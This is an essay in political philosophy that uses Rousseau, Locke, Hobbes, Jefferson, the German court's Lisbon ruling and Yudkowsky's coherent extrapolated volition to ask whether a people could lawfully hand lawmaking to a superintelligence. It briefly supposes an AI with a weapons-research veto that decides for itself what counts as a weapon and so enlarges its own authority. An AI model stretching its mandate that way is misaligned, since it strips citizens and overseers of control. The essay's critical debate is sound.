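Rousseau holds that a people always wants what is good for it but does not always see what that is (II.6). So it needs someone to draft its laws, and his ideal candidate sounds much like a superintelligence. It would be "a superior intelligence beholding all the passions of men without experiencing any of them" (II.7). It would know human nature thoroughly without sharing any of it, and would be willing to attend to our happiness even though its own did not depend on ours. He concludes that it would take gods to give men laws.

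Yet Rousseau gives the lawgiver no power, no place in the government and no share in sovereignty. His practical reason is that a man who both ruled and wrote the laws would write them to serve his own passions. Lycurgus gave up the throne of Sparta before he gave the city its laws, and most Greek towns asked foreigners to write theirs. This reason would not apply to the ideal lawgiver, who has no passions.

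The argument of principle would still apply. Rousseau says the people "cannot, even if it wishes, deprive itself of this incommunicable right" to make its laws. His reasons are that only the general will can bind individuals under the social pact, and that nobody can be sure the lawgiver's will agrees with the general will until the people has voted freely. A drafter who could provide evidence of this agreement without a vote would still lack the authority to make the laws binding.

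Rousseau's example is the decemvirs, ten men whom Rome appointed in the fifth century BC to write down its laws. They told the people that nothing they proposed could become law without the people's consent. The example is awkward, as Rousseau knew, because the same decemvirs, kept on for a second year, forbade the people to assemble and tried to make their own power permanent (III.18).

The people's vote is also a weaker check than it looks, because the voters may not understand what they are voting on. Rousseau admits that the crowd cannot understand wise men who speak in their own language, and that people see little benefit in the sacrifices good laws require until those laws have educated them. The lawgiver can therefore use neither force nor argument. Rousseau says the founders of nations solved this by crediting their own wisdom to the gods, "persuading without convincing". Citizens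 who vote yes on the word of an oracle have not been threatened, but they could not say why the law is good. Rousseau replies that an impostor's work soon perishes and that only wisdom makes laws last. Until then, however, the people have to live under the impostor's laws unless they can repeal them.

### The dictator who may not make laws

Laws work slowly, and a state that cannot suspend them in a crisis may perish because of them. Rousseau allows two remedies (IV.6). If a more active government is enough, one or two of its members may take charge, as when the Roman Senate told the consuls to see to the safety of the republic. If the laws themselves stand in the way, the state may name a dictator who suspends them all. The dictator also suspends the lawmaking power but does not acquire it, so he "can do anything, except make laws."

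Nobody votes on what the dictator does, but Rousseau thinks this acceptable because the general will is not in doubt, since the people wants above all for the state to survive. He limits the office to rare and obvious dangers, and to a very short term that nobody can extend. Roman dictators were appointed for six months and most resigned early, so they had time to deal with the emergency but not to plan anything else.

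Rousseau worried less that dictators would abuse the office than that Rome would weaken it by using it for ceremonies. He even thought the Romans should have appointed a dictator against Catiline, who plotted to seize power in 63 BC. The Senate relied on the consuls instead, and one of them, Cicero, had citizens put to death illegally and later had to answer for it. Rousseau says nobody could have made that complaint against a dictator. This is less reassuring than he seems to think, because it means a dictator could have killed the same men lawfully.

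Rousseau's dictator serves a fixed term and may do anything except make laws. Later Roman dictators broke both limits. Sulla took the office in 82 BC with no fixed term and with power to make laws, and Caesar took it for life in 44 BC. Rousseau blames the armies, and a general with an army hardly needs a legal title to take power. But then the legal limits were no use against the men most likely to ignore them. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 had an expiry date, as Rousseau's dictatorship does, but it let the cabinet make laws.

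Rousseau also describes a tribunate, a body that cannot make or carry out laws but can stop others from doing so (IV.5). The tribunes of Rome used this power to protect the people against the government. He says a well-tempered tribunate is the strongest support a good constitution can have, but one that is even slightly too strong upsets the whole state. He would have the law suspend it for set periods, so that each new tribune started with the power the law allowed, not what his predecessor had accumulated. He admits that no government had tried this.

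### Deputies with instructions

Poland was too large for its citizens to meet in one place, so in *Considerations on the Government of Poland* (1772) Rousseau compares the risks of direct voting with those of using deputies. He says a whole people is impossible to corrupt but easy to deceive, while its representatives are hard to deceive but easy to corrupt. He thinks corruption is worse, because one can explain a mistake to an honest man but can hardly restrain one who takes bribes. His example is England, where the court could not have afforded to bribe a new parliament every year but found it worthwhile to bribe one elected for seven years.

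Rousseau's remedies are frequent elections and binding instructions. Each local assembly would choose a committee to draft the instructions, then debate and approve them in full session and keep a copy signed by the deputies. When the deputies came home, a special meeting would examine what they had done and bar those who had disobeyed from standing again. On unforeseen matters, a deputy could give his own opinion, as long as he did nothing against his constituents' express will. Laws passed by the national assembly would bind everyone immediately. Rousseau says the local assemblies might cut off their deputies' heads, but they would have to obey the law and save their complaints for the next national assembly.

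Elsewhere in *Considerations on the Government of Poland*, Rousseau complains that only nobles have a vote, and says that under natural law no law can bind anyone who has not voted for it in person "or at least through representatives". The mention of representatives is hard to reconcile with his rejection of representation in *The Social Contract*, unless he means deputies bound by instructions.

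### Assemblies that nobody can cancel

Rousseau wants the people to have regular chances to use its right to dismiss the government, so he calls for assemblies on fixed dates that no official can cancel or postpone (III.13). The law itself convenes them, without a separate summons. While the people is assembled, the government has no authority, and the humblest citizen is as sacred as the first magistrate (III.14). Rousseau gives no exact rule for how often assemblies should meet, but he says they should be more frequent when the government is stronger.

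Each assembly opens with two questions, which nobody may leave out and on which the citizens vote separately (III.18). The first is whether to keep the present form of government, and the second is whether to leave it in the hands of the people now running it. So the citizens could keep the monarchy and dismiss the king. The fixed date matters as much as the questions, because a ruler who had to call the assembly himself could always put it off. With the date already set, he can't ban the assembly without openly breaking the law.

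Rousseau holds that silence counts as consent only while the people is free to object (II.1), and that the sovereign confirms old laws by not repealing them (III.11). Both principles depend on these meetings. But a ruler can ban meetings in the name of public order and then claim the people's support. Such a ruler, Rousseau says, "takes advantage of a silence he does not allow to be broken" (III.18).

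Fear can also make a vote worthless by turning it into applause (IV.2). Rousseau repeats a story from Tacitus about the Roman senators under the emperor Otho, who made a deafening noise while cursing his rival Vitellius, so that if Vitellius ever became their master, he would not know what each of them had said. Vitellius did become their master within months. So besides a legal right to object, citizens need a regular occasion to use it, and they must be able to vote no without worrying about who is watching.

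### How deeply the sovereign may sleep

Tuck argues in *The Sleeping Sovereign* that Rousseau separated sovereignty from government so that busy people could have a democracy. In the *Letters Written from the Mountain* (1764), Rousseau told the Genevans that they were merchants and artisans, not Romans or Spartans, and could not attend to government all the time. On Tuck's reading, they need not debate the fundamental laws they vote on, since Rousseau thought that well-informed citizens would decide best if they did not communicate beforehand (*Social Contract* II.3). Massachusetts held a popular vote on fundamental law in 1778. *The People Reconsidered*, Huq's review of Tuck's book, reports that voters rejected the proposed constitution by 9,972 to 2,063.

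The book's title comes from a passage in *De Cive* (1642) where Hobbes imagines a people that elects a monarch for life and asks who holds supreme power while the monarch lives. His answer depends on what the people has arranged about its meetings. He compares the time between meetings to a king's sleep, during which the king gives no commands but keeps his power.

| What the people has arranged | Hobbes's comparison | Who holds the power |
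|---|---|---|
| It may meet at set times during the monarch's life | A king who is awake and can recall his deputy | The people, which may dismiss the monarch early |
| It will meet at a set time and place after his death | A king who takes his power back when he wakes | The people, though the monarch has the use of it |
| It has made no plan to meet again | A king who never wakes | The monarch, who may choose his successor |
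| It may meet only if the monarch calls it | A king who cannot wake until his deputy agrees | The monarch, because the people has dissolved |

In the last case, Hobbes thinks the monarch may keep or break a promise to call a meeting, because the people to whom he made it no longer exists. Tuck writes in the *Preface* (2016) that Hobbes offered the sleeping sovereign only as a theoretical possibility, and that the idea really mattered to Rousseau. Both philosophers think a people that has lost the right to meet is no longer a people. But Hobbes thinks a people can validly give up that right and that its members then owe the monarch obedience, while Rousseau thinks they owe him nothing.

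Few modern states clearly pass Hobbes's test. Huq points out that Americans cannot amend their Constitution without the consent of Congress or the states, so in Hobbes's terms the American people has dissolved. A reviewer in the London Review of Books asks how a dormant sovereign can still have a will. The reviewer also denies that Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union was an act of the sovereign people, because the government called it at a time that suited the governing party.

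Spencer McKay, in *Plebiscites, Referendums, and Ballot Initiatives as Institutions of Popular Sovereignty*, distinguishes four ways of turning Rousseau's theory into popular votes. One is Tuck's version, in which the people vote rarely, on constitutions. The nineteenth-century writers Moritz Rittinghausen and Victor Considerant wanted citizens to pass every law themselves, and Considerant held that a people which delegates its sovereignty abdicates it. They shared Rousseau's suspicion of deputies but gave up his distinction between sovereign and government. Rousseau is unlikely to have agreed with them, since he thought only a people of gods could govern itself democratically (III.4).

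Napoleon Bonaparte's supporters held that a single leader could represent the sovereign people if they voted for him. The French constitution limited his term as consul to ten years, and in 1802 his supporters used a plebiscite to get round the limit. McKay recounts that Bonaparte rewrote the question himself. Voters signed a register in a yes or no column, so anyone who opened it could see how they had voted. The official count was over 3.5 million in favour and fewer than 10,000 against. Another plebiscite in 1804 approved a hereditary empire.

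The second question at Rousseau's assemblies, whether to leave the present rulers in charge, looks like a plebiscite. McKay replies that Rousseau's citizens must have a real choice, and that the lopsided results of many plebiscites suggest voters did not have one. Rousseau could have accepted a consul for life, or even a hereditary emperor, as a provisional arrangement. But the French could vote on Bonaparte again only when he asked them to, which is the last of Hobbes's four cases.

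According to McKay, the Marquis de Condorcet's 1793 draft constitution fits Rousseau best. Under its "censure of the people", a citizen with fifty signatures could make the local assembly consider a proposal to change a law. With enough support, the proposal would go up through the district and the region to the national assembly. If the national assembly refused to consider it, every local assembly would vote on the same question, and if the local assemblies disagreed with the national assembly, the country would replace its representatives. McKay quotes Jeffrey Lenowitz and Melissa Schwartzberg, who say that Rousseau's sovereign must be "a very light sleeper". Condorcet's procedure meets this requirement by letting the people act without waiting for their representatives to consult them.

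Condorcet's scheme gives citizens more power than Rousseau allowed them. Rousseau calls an assembly unlawful unless the law has fixed its date or the proper officials have summoned it (III.13). McKay notes that in the *Letters* Rousseau also let the government reject citizens' proposals for new laws. Ethan Putterman concludes that in Rousseau's system only the government may regularly act on the need for a new law. On this reading, the people must ratify the laws but need not draft them.

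Putterman's reading fits the text well, including the role of the lawgiver, who drafts what others enact. But it makes it harder to treat the people's silence as consent. If only the government can put a repeal to the vote, a bad law may survive because no official proposed repealing it, so the people's silence is weak evidence that they accept it. Rousseau's two set questions are a partial remedy, because they always allow the people to dismiss a government that will not propose what they want. Without those questions, a people that could only ratify would have no lawful way to remove a law its government wanted to keep.

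## Whether a people may bind its own later decisions

A people that can repeal any decision at its next assembly can repeal its best ones when its judgment is poor. Some voters would want a superintelligence to rule for this reason, because they trust their own judgment today more than the country's judgment in ten years. Rousseau would object that it is absurd for a will to bind itself for the future. The obvious reply is that people and states do this constantly. A man promises to repay a loan, a government signs a treaty, and a constitution forbids later parliaments to censor newspapers.

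In I.7, Rousseau says that a people can make engagements with foreigners, because it acts as a single individual towards outsiders, though even a treaty may not make it submit to another sovereign. But it cannot impose on itself a law that it cannot break, since that would be like a man making a contract with himself. Hobbes had already argued in *Leviathan* that someone obliged only to himself has no obligation, because he can release himself. Only a lender can release a borrower, so ordinary promises like the borrower's do not refute Rousseau, though constitutions might.

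### Ulysses and his crew

The usual defence of self-binding comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. The social theorist Jon Elster built a general theory on this story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). According to Verbeek (2007), Elster defines committing oneself as acting now in a way that leaves one fewer options later.

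Kis (2009) argues in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* that Ulysses remains his own master while tied up because he identifies with his calm judgment and disowns the frenzy he expects, and because the crew only carry out his order. If he had left them to decide whether and when to untie him, he would have surrendered his self-government to them.

Spinoza had already applied the story to kings, who tell their judges to disregard any royal command that breaks the law. Elster's later book, *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), quotes another of Spinoza's examples, the kings of Persia, who could not repeal a law once they had established it. Spinoza cites chapter 6 of the Book of Daniel, which is an odd choice. In that chapter, jealous officials trap Daniel, King Darius's best minister, by persuading the king to sign an unalterable decree against praying to anyone but himself. Darius spends the rest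 of the day looking for a way to spare Daniel, fails, and has him thrown to the lions, which Daniel survives only by a miracle.

By 2000 Elster doubted that constitutions fit his model of self-binding. He quoted the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. He thought the remark too strong, but closer to the truth than the view that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. Constitution-makers also tend to write during a crisis, so they may be less calm than the successors they bind. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster 2003) returns to the traditional picture, in which people use decisions made calmly to forestall decisions made in passion, and distinguishes strategic from non-strategic precommitment. A king who gives up the power to cancel his debts, for example, may want to reassure lenders rather than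 guard against a fit of madness.

Elster also doubted that a society could bind itself as Ulysses did, because it usually has nothing outside itself, like the mast and crew, to hold it. Anthony de Jasay similarly argues in *Government, Bound or Unbound?* (Cato Unbound, 2008) that the metaphor suits governments badly, because the people who run them gain by exceeding their limits and have the means to do so. A superintelligence would remove this difficulty, since it would be a crew that no captain could bribe or overpower. But Ulysses' crew untied him once they had passed the island, and under the original referendum nobody could make the superintelligence release the people.

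Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They have his orders from before the song began, and they know when they have passed the island. A machine that protected a vote of 2030 against a vote of 2050 would have no such landmark to show which vote to trust. Jeremy Waldron, whose objections Kis reports, thinks the comparison with Ulysses fails because citizens disagree in good faith, and a later majority that disagrees with an earlier one has not gone mad. Waldron says that if the worry is panic, a delay would deal with it.

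### Limits, thresholds and substitutes

Voters can try to bind their successors in three ways, alone or combined. They can rule out certain decisions, as the First Amendment does by forbidding Congress to abridge free speech. They can make a decision harder to change, for instance by requiring a two-thirds vote. Or they can give someone else the right to decide. A ban on censorship need not give anyone a new power to censor, and a two-thirds rule only requires more people to agree. But if voters give a superintelligence the right to decide about censorship, it becomes their ruler on that subject.

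The difference is less clear in practice, because someone has to decide what counts as censorship. Judges who interpret a ban on it get some of the power the ban took from parliament. Waldron's other main objection is that such judges are therefore unlike the crew, who had a precise order and did not need to interpret it.

Stephen Holmes offered the best-known defence of constitutional limits in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). He asked how the consent of the governed can be compatible with a constitution that pre-empts later consent, and answered that some limits create the power they seem to restrict. A crowd must settle how it will decide before it can decide anything, and it would never reach a decision if the losers of every vote could reopen the questions of who votes and how votes are counted. In a review of Holmes's later book *Passions and Constraint*, St. John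 stresses that Holmes defends limits on the majority as instruments of democracy rather than by appeal to individual rights, as other liberals do.

Waldron replies that settling a procedure is not precommitment, since any decision remains possible under it. That seems right about voting rules, but it does little to weaken Holmes's argument. A law fixing elections every four years stops a parliament from postponing one, and this makes the voters freer. However, Holmes's argument does not help supporters of permanent rule by the machine, because it justifies rules that preserve later voters' power to decide, which permanent rule would remove.

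Kis offers the supporters more, because he drops the assumption that the people must expect to lose its senses. A sane people may have good reason to authorize a better-informed body, such as an elected parliament, because that body is likelier to decide correctly. A superintelligence would easily satisfy this condition. But Kis also requires the people to keep control, which it can do by instructing, removing or overruling the body. Voters cannot instruct members of parliament, but they can remove them at the next election. Their representatives can overrule constitutional judges by amending the constitution, if amendment is not too difficult. The original referendum would leave the people with none of these methods.

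### What an unlimited power can do to itself

English lawyers met the same problem when they asked whether one Parliament could bind the next. Bacon, whom Mortenson and Bagley quote, held that a Parliament could "extinguish or transfer their owne authority", even by handing all of it to the king, but could not keep that authority whole while restraining its use. He compared this to a man who has the power to kill someone but cannot keep him alive while stopping him from breathing.

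In his history of Henry VII's reign, Bacon gives the example of an act of 1495 which promised that nobody who fought for the reigning king would suffer for it later, even by a later Act of Parliament. Bacon called the attempt to bind later Parliaments illusory and compared it to a man declaring in his will that any later will he made would be void.

Bacon's view has the strange result that Parliament can abolish itself but cannot make its successors wait a year before repealing a law. By the same reasoning, a people could submit permanently to a superintelligence but could not impose a cooling-off period on its later decisions. Rousseau agrees with Bacon that a sovereign cannot restrain itself while remaining sovereign, but he denies that it can transfer its authority. Locke denies that a parliament can transfer its authority, but he does not object to a people restraining its legislature.

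The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that logic does not settle the question. He compared two kinds of divine omnipotence, which he called continuing and self-embracing. A God with continuing omnipotence has the same unlimited powers at every moment, so nothing he does today can reduce what he can do tomorrow. A God with self-embracing omnipotence can do anything, including give up his omnipotence for good. Each idea is coherent, though no being could have both kinds. Hart thought that British courts attributed the continuing kind to Parliament, which is why it could not protect a statute from repeal by a later Parliament. But this was a fact about what the courts accepted, and they might have accepted the self-embracing kind instead.

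Hart's distinction weakens Rousseau's charge of absurdity. It is at least conceivable that a people could have the power to limit itself permanently, so Rousseau needs a reason to think that no people has it. His best reason is moral. People who must obey a decision later have as good a claim to decide as those who originally voted on it. This claim is hardest to answer when the later people are not the original voters.

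### Parents and children

Locke says in §116 that a man must keep his own promises but cannot by any agreement bind his children or their descendants. So each child may choose a government on coming of age.

In 1689 the English Parliament used the kind of language that Locke's rule forbids when it submitted itself, its heirs and its posterity to William and Mary "for ever". A century later Edmund Burke cited those words to deny that the English had a right to choose their kings. Even if they had once had that right, he wrote, they had renounced it in 1689 for themselves and all their descendants. Thomas Paine answered in *Rights of Man* (1791) that no parliament has ever had the power to bind posterity to the end of time.

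In a letter to James Madison from Paris in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years. He concluded that every law and constitution should expire after nineteen years, and that to enforce one for longer was "an act of force, and not of right." He rejected the reply that a new generation could repeal whatever it disliked. The people cannot assemble themselves, he wrote, their representation is unequal, and factions and private interests obstruct repeal. A law may therefore survive without anyone having consented to it.

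Madison's answer the following February was mostly practical. Laws that kept expiring would unsettle property, and later generations benefit from works that earlier ones borrowed to pay for. His philosophical objection is harder to answer. If silence never counts as consent, then nobody who comes of age has agreed to majority rule either, and each new adult would have to accept it expressly before any vote could bind him. Madison was probably right that Jefferson's rule was unworkable for ordinary law. But his answer works better for statutes, which the young can campaign to change once they can vote, than for a ruler they inherit and can't remove.

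Jefferson had also attacked wartime proposals to appoint a dictator in Virginia. As Mortenson and Bagley recount, he said that the laws of nature forbade a legislature from transferring its powers to others "without consulting the people." This suggests that a transfer might be valid if the people were consulted, but by his later reckoning it would remain valid for only nineteen years.

Under Article 28 of the declaration of rights in France's 1793 constitution, a people had the right to review, reform and change its constitution at any time, and one generation could not subject future generations to its laws. Voters approved the constitution, but that October the Convention, the governing assembly, postponed applying it until the war was over, and it never took effect.

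### Germany and the Treaty of Lisbon

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to decide in 2009 how far a parliament may commit its country to an outside authority. The Treaty of Lisbon gave the European Union new powers, and a member of parliament, the Left party's parliamentary group and several other citizens asked the court to stop Germany from ratifying it. On 30 June the court approved the treaty but struck down an accompanying statute because it gave the two chambers of parliament too little say over later extensions of the Union's powers. Germany could ratify the treaty only after parliament replaced the statute, which it did that September.

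The court began from the right to vote. Every citizen has a right, grounded in human dignity, to an equal share in governing. A parliament could hollow out that right, even while elections continued, by giving away the powers it is elected to exercise. The court said that the German constitution does not place anyone under "an inescapable political power" whose course citizens cannot freely decide. It also argued, much as Locke does in §141, that the people had given their representatives no mandate to dispose of the constitution's core principles, which Article 79 puts beyond amendment.

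The German constitution also calls for a united Europe, so the court could not forbid transfers altogether. It allowed parliament to transfer even lawmaking powers for an unlimited period, on three conditions. Parliament must specify the powers and may not issue a blanket authorization. It may not let the Union determine the extent of its own powers, an ability German lawyers call *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. And it must in principle be able to take the powers back without the Union or the other members being able to stop it. The treaty met the last condition because any member may leave without giving reasons, and its departure takes effect two years after notice even if the negotiations fail. The court called membership a "reversible self-commitment".

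The ban on *Kompetenz-Kompetenz* rests on the observation that institutions tend to enlarge their powers even when they keep to their mandate. The court accepted some of this as part of integration. But if a body could interpret its own mandate with no outside check, it might end up controlling the basis of its own authority. The same would be true of an AI that could veto weapons research and had the final say on what counted as a weapon.

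Some clauses of the treaty let the member governments move a subject from unanimous to majority voting, which would end Germany's veto on that subject. The court held that the German representative could not agree to this without parliament's prior approval, and that parliament's silence would not count as approval. It also held that parliament must keep substantial room to decide on criminal law, the police and army, taxing and spending, welfare, and cultural matters such as schools and family law. Sending troops abroad would always need the Bundestag's consent.

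Parliament could not take Germany into a European federal state, because doing so would transfer the country's sovereignty irrevocably. The court reserved that step to "the directly declared will of the German people alone." It was thinking of a merger with other peoples, and it said that the new federation would have to meet the full democratic standards of a state. A referendum therefore seems able to give up sovereignty, which Rousseau says no people can do, but Germans would still vote for those who governed them. The court also left open whether the people, when adopting a new constitution, would have to respect the core principles that bind parliament, so it did not decide whether Germans could vote to put themselves under a master.

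Other lawyers criticized the judgment. Schönberger (2009) argues that judges who meant what they wrote should never have approved the treaty. Halberstam and Möllers (2009) call the court's view of withdrawal "somewhat sloppy", though Britain later showed that withdrawal was a real option when it left the Union in January 2020, three and a half years after its referendum. Grimm, in *Defending Sovereign Statehood against Transforming the European Union into a State*, examines two dangers, the Union's open conversion into a state and a gradual loss of national lawmaking. A court can easily recognize a treaty that founds a new state, but after forty modest transfers of power nobody may be able to say which one made elections pointless.

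### Where self-binding becomes submission

Rousseau later accepted one way for a people to bind its future decisions. In *Considerations on the Government of Poland* he repeats that a political body cannot give itself irrevocable laws. But he sees nothing unreasonable in a rule that it may revoke its laws only with the same solemnity with which it made them, and he calls this the only chain it can put on itself for the future. He is even willing to require unanimity to make or repeal Poland's fundamental laws.

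So Rousseau accepts high thresholds in principle, but he would object if dismissing the machine took a larger majority than appointing it, such as two-thirds rather than a simple majority. He would also object to any threshold that protected the machine's tenure rather than a law, since rulers hold only a commission. And he would reject an unamendable clause, such as Article 79 of Germany's Basic Law, if it were used to bind the people itself and not just parliament. For him, submission begins when the people must accept someone else's decision and has no lawful way to reject it.

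Locke sees nothing absurd in binding oneself. He says in §14 that a Swiss and an Indian who strike a bargain in the woods of America must both keep it, because keeping faith "belongs to men, as men". A people may also entrust lawmaking to an assembly for ever, though the assembly can forfeit that power (§243). As secretary to the owners of Carolina, Locke helped with a constitution for the colony in 1669, though scholars dispute how much of it he wrote. The owners declared the constitution "sacred and unalterable", but later altered it several times. Acts of the colony's parliament, by contrast, were to lapse after a hundred years.

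For Locke, a promise binds the adults who consented to it, but not their children. It cannot give a ruler power that the promisers never had, or take away their right to judge whether the ruler has betrayed them. Within those limits a people may bind itself more tightly than Rousseau allows, and it would be submitting to a master only if it gave up that judgment or the means of acting on it.

Voters who fear acting in panic could get most of the protection they want without breaking Locke's or Rousseau's rules. They could require two referendums, a year apart, for any change to the constitution, and order the machine to block the change until it passed the second vote. Rousseau would ask that this rule had also passed two referendums. During that year the machine would be acting like Ulysses' crew, who kept him tied to the mast because he had ordered them to. If it could still block the change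 after the voters approved it a second time, it would no longer be carrying out their order.

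## Whether a machine that knows the general will could enact it without a vote

A machine that holds up a law until a second vote is following the people's instructions. Its supporters might say that a superintelligence would not need instructions, because it would already know what the people wants. They could accept that a people cannot transfer its will, and argue:

1. The general will aims at the citizens' common good.
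2. What serves the common good is a matter of fact.
3. A superintelligence could know that fact better than any assembly.
4. So it could know the general will better than any assembly.
5. The general will is each citizen's own will.
6. So citizens who obey the machine's laws obey only themselves.

On this argument the people give nothing away, so Rousseau's objections to a master seem not to apply. Suppose everyone in a fishing town wants the cod to last. The town meeting sets a yearly catch of 10,000 tonnes, but the machine knows that the stock will collapse if the boats take more than 6,000. If it imposes the lower limit, it gives the townspeople the lasting stock they want.

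Rousseau supplies most of the premises for arguing that a machine could enact the general will without a vote. In II.3 he says that the general will is always right, but that "it does not follow that the deliberations of the people are always equally correct". He distinguishes the general will from the "will of all", which is only the sum of private wishes, so even a unanimous vote can miss the common good. In II.6 he calls the people a "blind multitude" that often does not know what it wills. In I.7 he says that the community will compel anyone who refuses to obey the general will, and that such a person "will be forced to be free". In IV.2 he says that an outvoted citizen was mistaken about the general will, and would have got the opposite of what he willed if his side had won. By the same reasoning, perhaps a superintelligence could tell a majority that it is mistaken about its own will.

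### What Rousseau says a vote does

Other passages count against letting the machine enact laws without a vote. Rousseau says the general will must "come from all and apply to all" (II.4). The machine's limit on the catch would apply to every boat in the town, but the townspeople would not have made it. He also says that what any man commands on his own authority is not a law, and that the people ought to make the laws because they have to obey them (II.6). The general will "is found by counting votes" (IV.2), and nobody can take from citizens the right to vote on laws (IV.1).

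Rousseau's remark about forcing a citizen to be free supports rule by a machine less than it seems to. He is describing a man who enjoys the rights of a citizen without doing his share, like a skipper who votes for a catch limit and then lands extra cod at night. His neighbours make him obey a law that he and they have already passed. Rousseau defends this because it protects each citizen from depending on any other person. He later wrote in the *Letters Written from the Mountain* that liberty consists less in doing one's own will than in not being subject to someone else's.

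The machine's supporters can reply that a machine with no will of its own does not subject anyone to another's will. But this may not be enough to make citizens free. *Freedom, Dependence, and the General Will* distinguishes two ways in which Rousseau's general will makes them free, as a precondition of their freedom and as an embodiment of it. The machine's laws could supply the precondition by stopping the big boats from ruining the small ones. It is harder to see how those laws could embody the freedom of people who did not help make them.

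Rousseau's remark about the outvoted citizen holds only if the majority still has the qualities of the general will. When the majority has lost them, he says, freedom is no longer possible whichever side one takes. He does not say that the right to make laws then passes to whoever knows better.

### Two readings of the general will

In *Rousseau's Legacy in Two Conceptions of the General Will*, Christopher Bertram (2012) finds two conceptions of the general will in these texts. On the democratic conception, the general will is whatever the citizens decide when they legislate together as the sovereign. On the transcendent conception, it is a fact about the society, and the laws people pass may or may not match it. Bertram thinks Rousseau may be able to reconcile the two, but that the tension between them shows in Rousseau's mixed feelings about democracy.

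On the transcendent reading, a vote is a way of finding out what the general will already is. Some modern writers defend democracy on these grounds, typically starting from Condorcet's jury theorem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Jacques Rousseau*. If each of 1,001 voters has a 55 percent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they judge independently, the majority will be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Bertram considers the theorem's connection with Rousseau tenuous. Anyone who values voting for its accuracy should be willing to replace it with something more accurate. They could ask for proof that the machine was reliable, but if they got it, they would have no remaining objection in principle.

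On the democratic reading, the fourth step of the supporters' argument does not follow from the first three. There is no general will about the catch until the town votes, so the machine cannot know it beforehand. It can know which limit would save the cod and which limit the town is likely to choose, but neither is a law. This objection to AI rule is much stronger, because improving the machine would not weaken it.

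The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a reading of Rousseau that would reduce the tension. He may have meant that citizens who vote under the right conditions will converge on laws that serve their common interest, and that a state without those conditions is not legitimate. On this reading, a law needs a real vote as well as good content, so a machine that helped with the content still could not enact the law without a vote.

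Rousseau's texts suggest he moved towards requiring the vote. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* (Canon, 2022) compares three of them. In the *Discourse on Political Economy* (1755), Rousseau wrote that rulers need only be just to be sure of following the general will, and that a well-intentioned government rarely needs to call an assembly. This position strongly supports letting the machine rule without a vote. In the Geneva Manuscript, an early draft of *The Social Contract*, he still considered letting a people entrust rule to a master it had confidence in. He dropped or rewrote these passages before publishing the book in 1762, and Canon argues that each change removed a way of knowing the general will without asking the citizens.

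Canon's case looks stronger than the earlier scholarly view that the differences between the draft and the book were minor or stylistic, since Rousseau left no chapter of the draft unchanged. Canon also says that no citizen knows enough to calculate the general will. A superintelligence might, so that reason for voting would be much weaker. Canon's other reason, that voting improves the voters' judgment, would still hold. Each voter learns from the result how everyone else sees the common good and can take that into account next time.

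Even the transcendent reading supports rule by the machine only if there is a common good to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that Rousseau needs citizens to live in broadly similar circumstances, so that a general law affects them all in much the same way. Suppose the fishing town has three trawler owners and 400 deckhands. A low catch limit would force an owner to give up his second boat and leave a deckhand unable to pay his rent. They may both want the cod to last and still disagree about how fast to cut the catch, without either being mistaken. A superintelligence could predict how each proposal would affect each household, but it might find no limit that was best for everybody, and somebody would then have to decide whose losses mattered more.

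### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), proposes a goal for a superintelligence that resembles the transcendent reading. The machine would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had "grown up farther together". In his example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition". Likewise, the fishing town has decided on a limit of 10,000 tonnes, but its volition is for whatever limit preserves the cod. The machine would work out everyone's volition, act where the volitions agree, and leave options open where they do not.

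Like Rousseau, Yudkowsky separates what people want from what they choose in ignorance, and looks for what their wills have in common. Beyond that the two ideas differ in nearly every respect:

| | General will | Coherent extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|
| Whose will it is | The citizens of one state | All humanity |
| Which will counts | What citizens now want for their common good | What people would want if they were wiser and better |
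| How to find it | Count the citizens' votes | Have a machine model people's minds |
| Weight of each person | Equal | Greater for strong and settled wishes |
| What it may decide | Laws that apply to everyone | Possibly anything |
| Duty to obey it | Yes | None |

Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. He also admits that if 80 percent of people were still selfish after their wishes were extrapolated, they might disenfranchise the other 20 percent. Rousseau would not call that disenfranchisement a law, because it would not treat all citizens alike.

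The last row of the table matters most for the right to rule. Yudkowsky says that such a machine would have "no moral authority", and that if it disagreed with him he would have no duty to change his mind. He presents building it as a decent way for the builders of a superintelligence to avoid imposing their own values on everyone else. Anyone arguing that citizens must obey the machine would need a further argument.

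Yudkowsky is also much stricter with human rulers than with a machine. He says that if Fred has heard the argument about the boxes and still disagrees, Fred's disagreement is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He relaxes this rule for a machine because people guess badly at what others want and are too fond of interfering in their lives. On the democratic reading of Rousseau, Fred's protest would count against the machine as well, even if the machine was right about the diamond.

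Yudkowsky did expect direct voting to return once people were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions, but the machine's own calculations would determine when they had reached that point. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could stop the machine before its builders set it irrevocably in motion. That would give one person a single veto, while Rousseau wants the whole people to vote on every law.

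Eliezer Yudkowsky said his essay "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" was out of date two days after he wrote it. It described both a world to live in and a starting point from which humanity's extrapolated will might choose something else, such as a constitution or a legislature, but he decided that only the starting point mattered. He also warned that he might drop the whole idea in 2005. In 2022 he wrote that the idea was far out of reach for a first attempt at building such a machine because human values are so complex.

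### The cancelled referendum

A machine might also predict only how people would vote, and leave them to judge the common good. Suppose a country has held 1,000 referendums, and the machine correctly predicted 990 of the results. The government now stops holding referendums and enacts whatever the machine predicts voters would have chosen.

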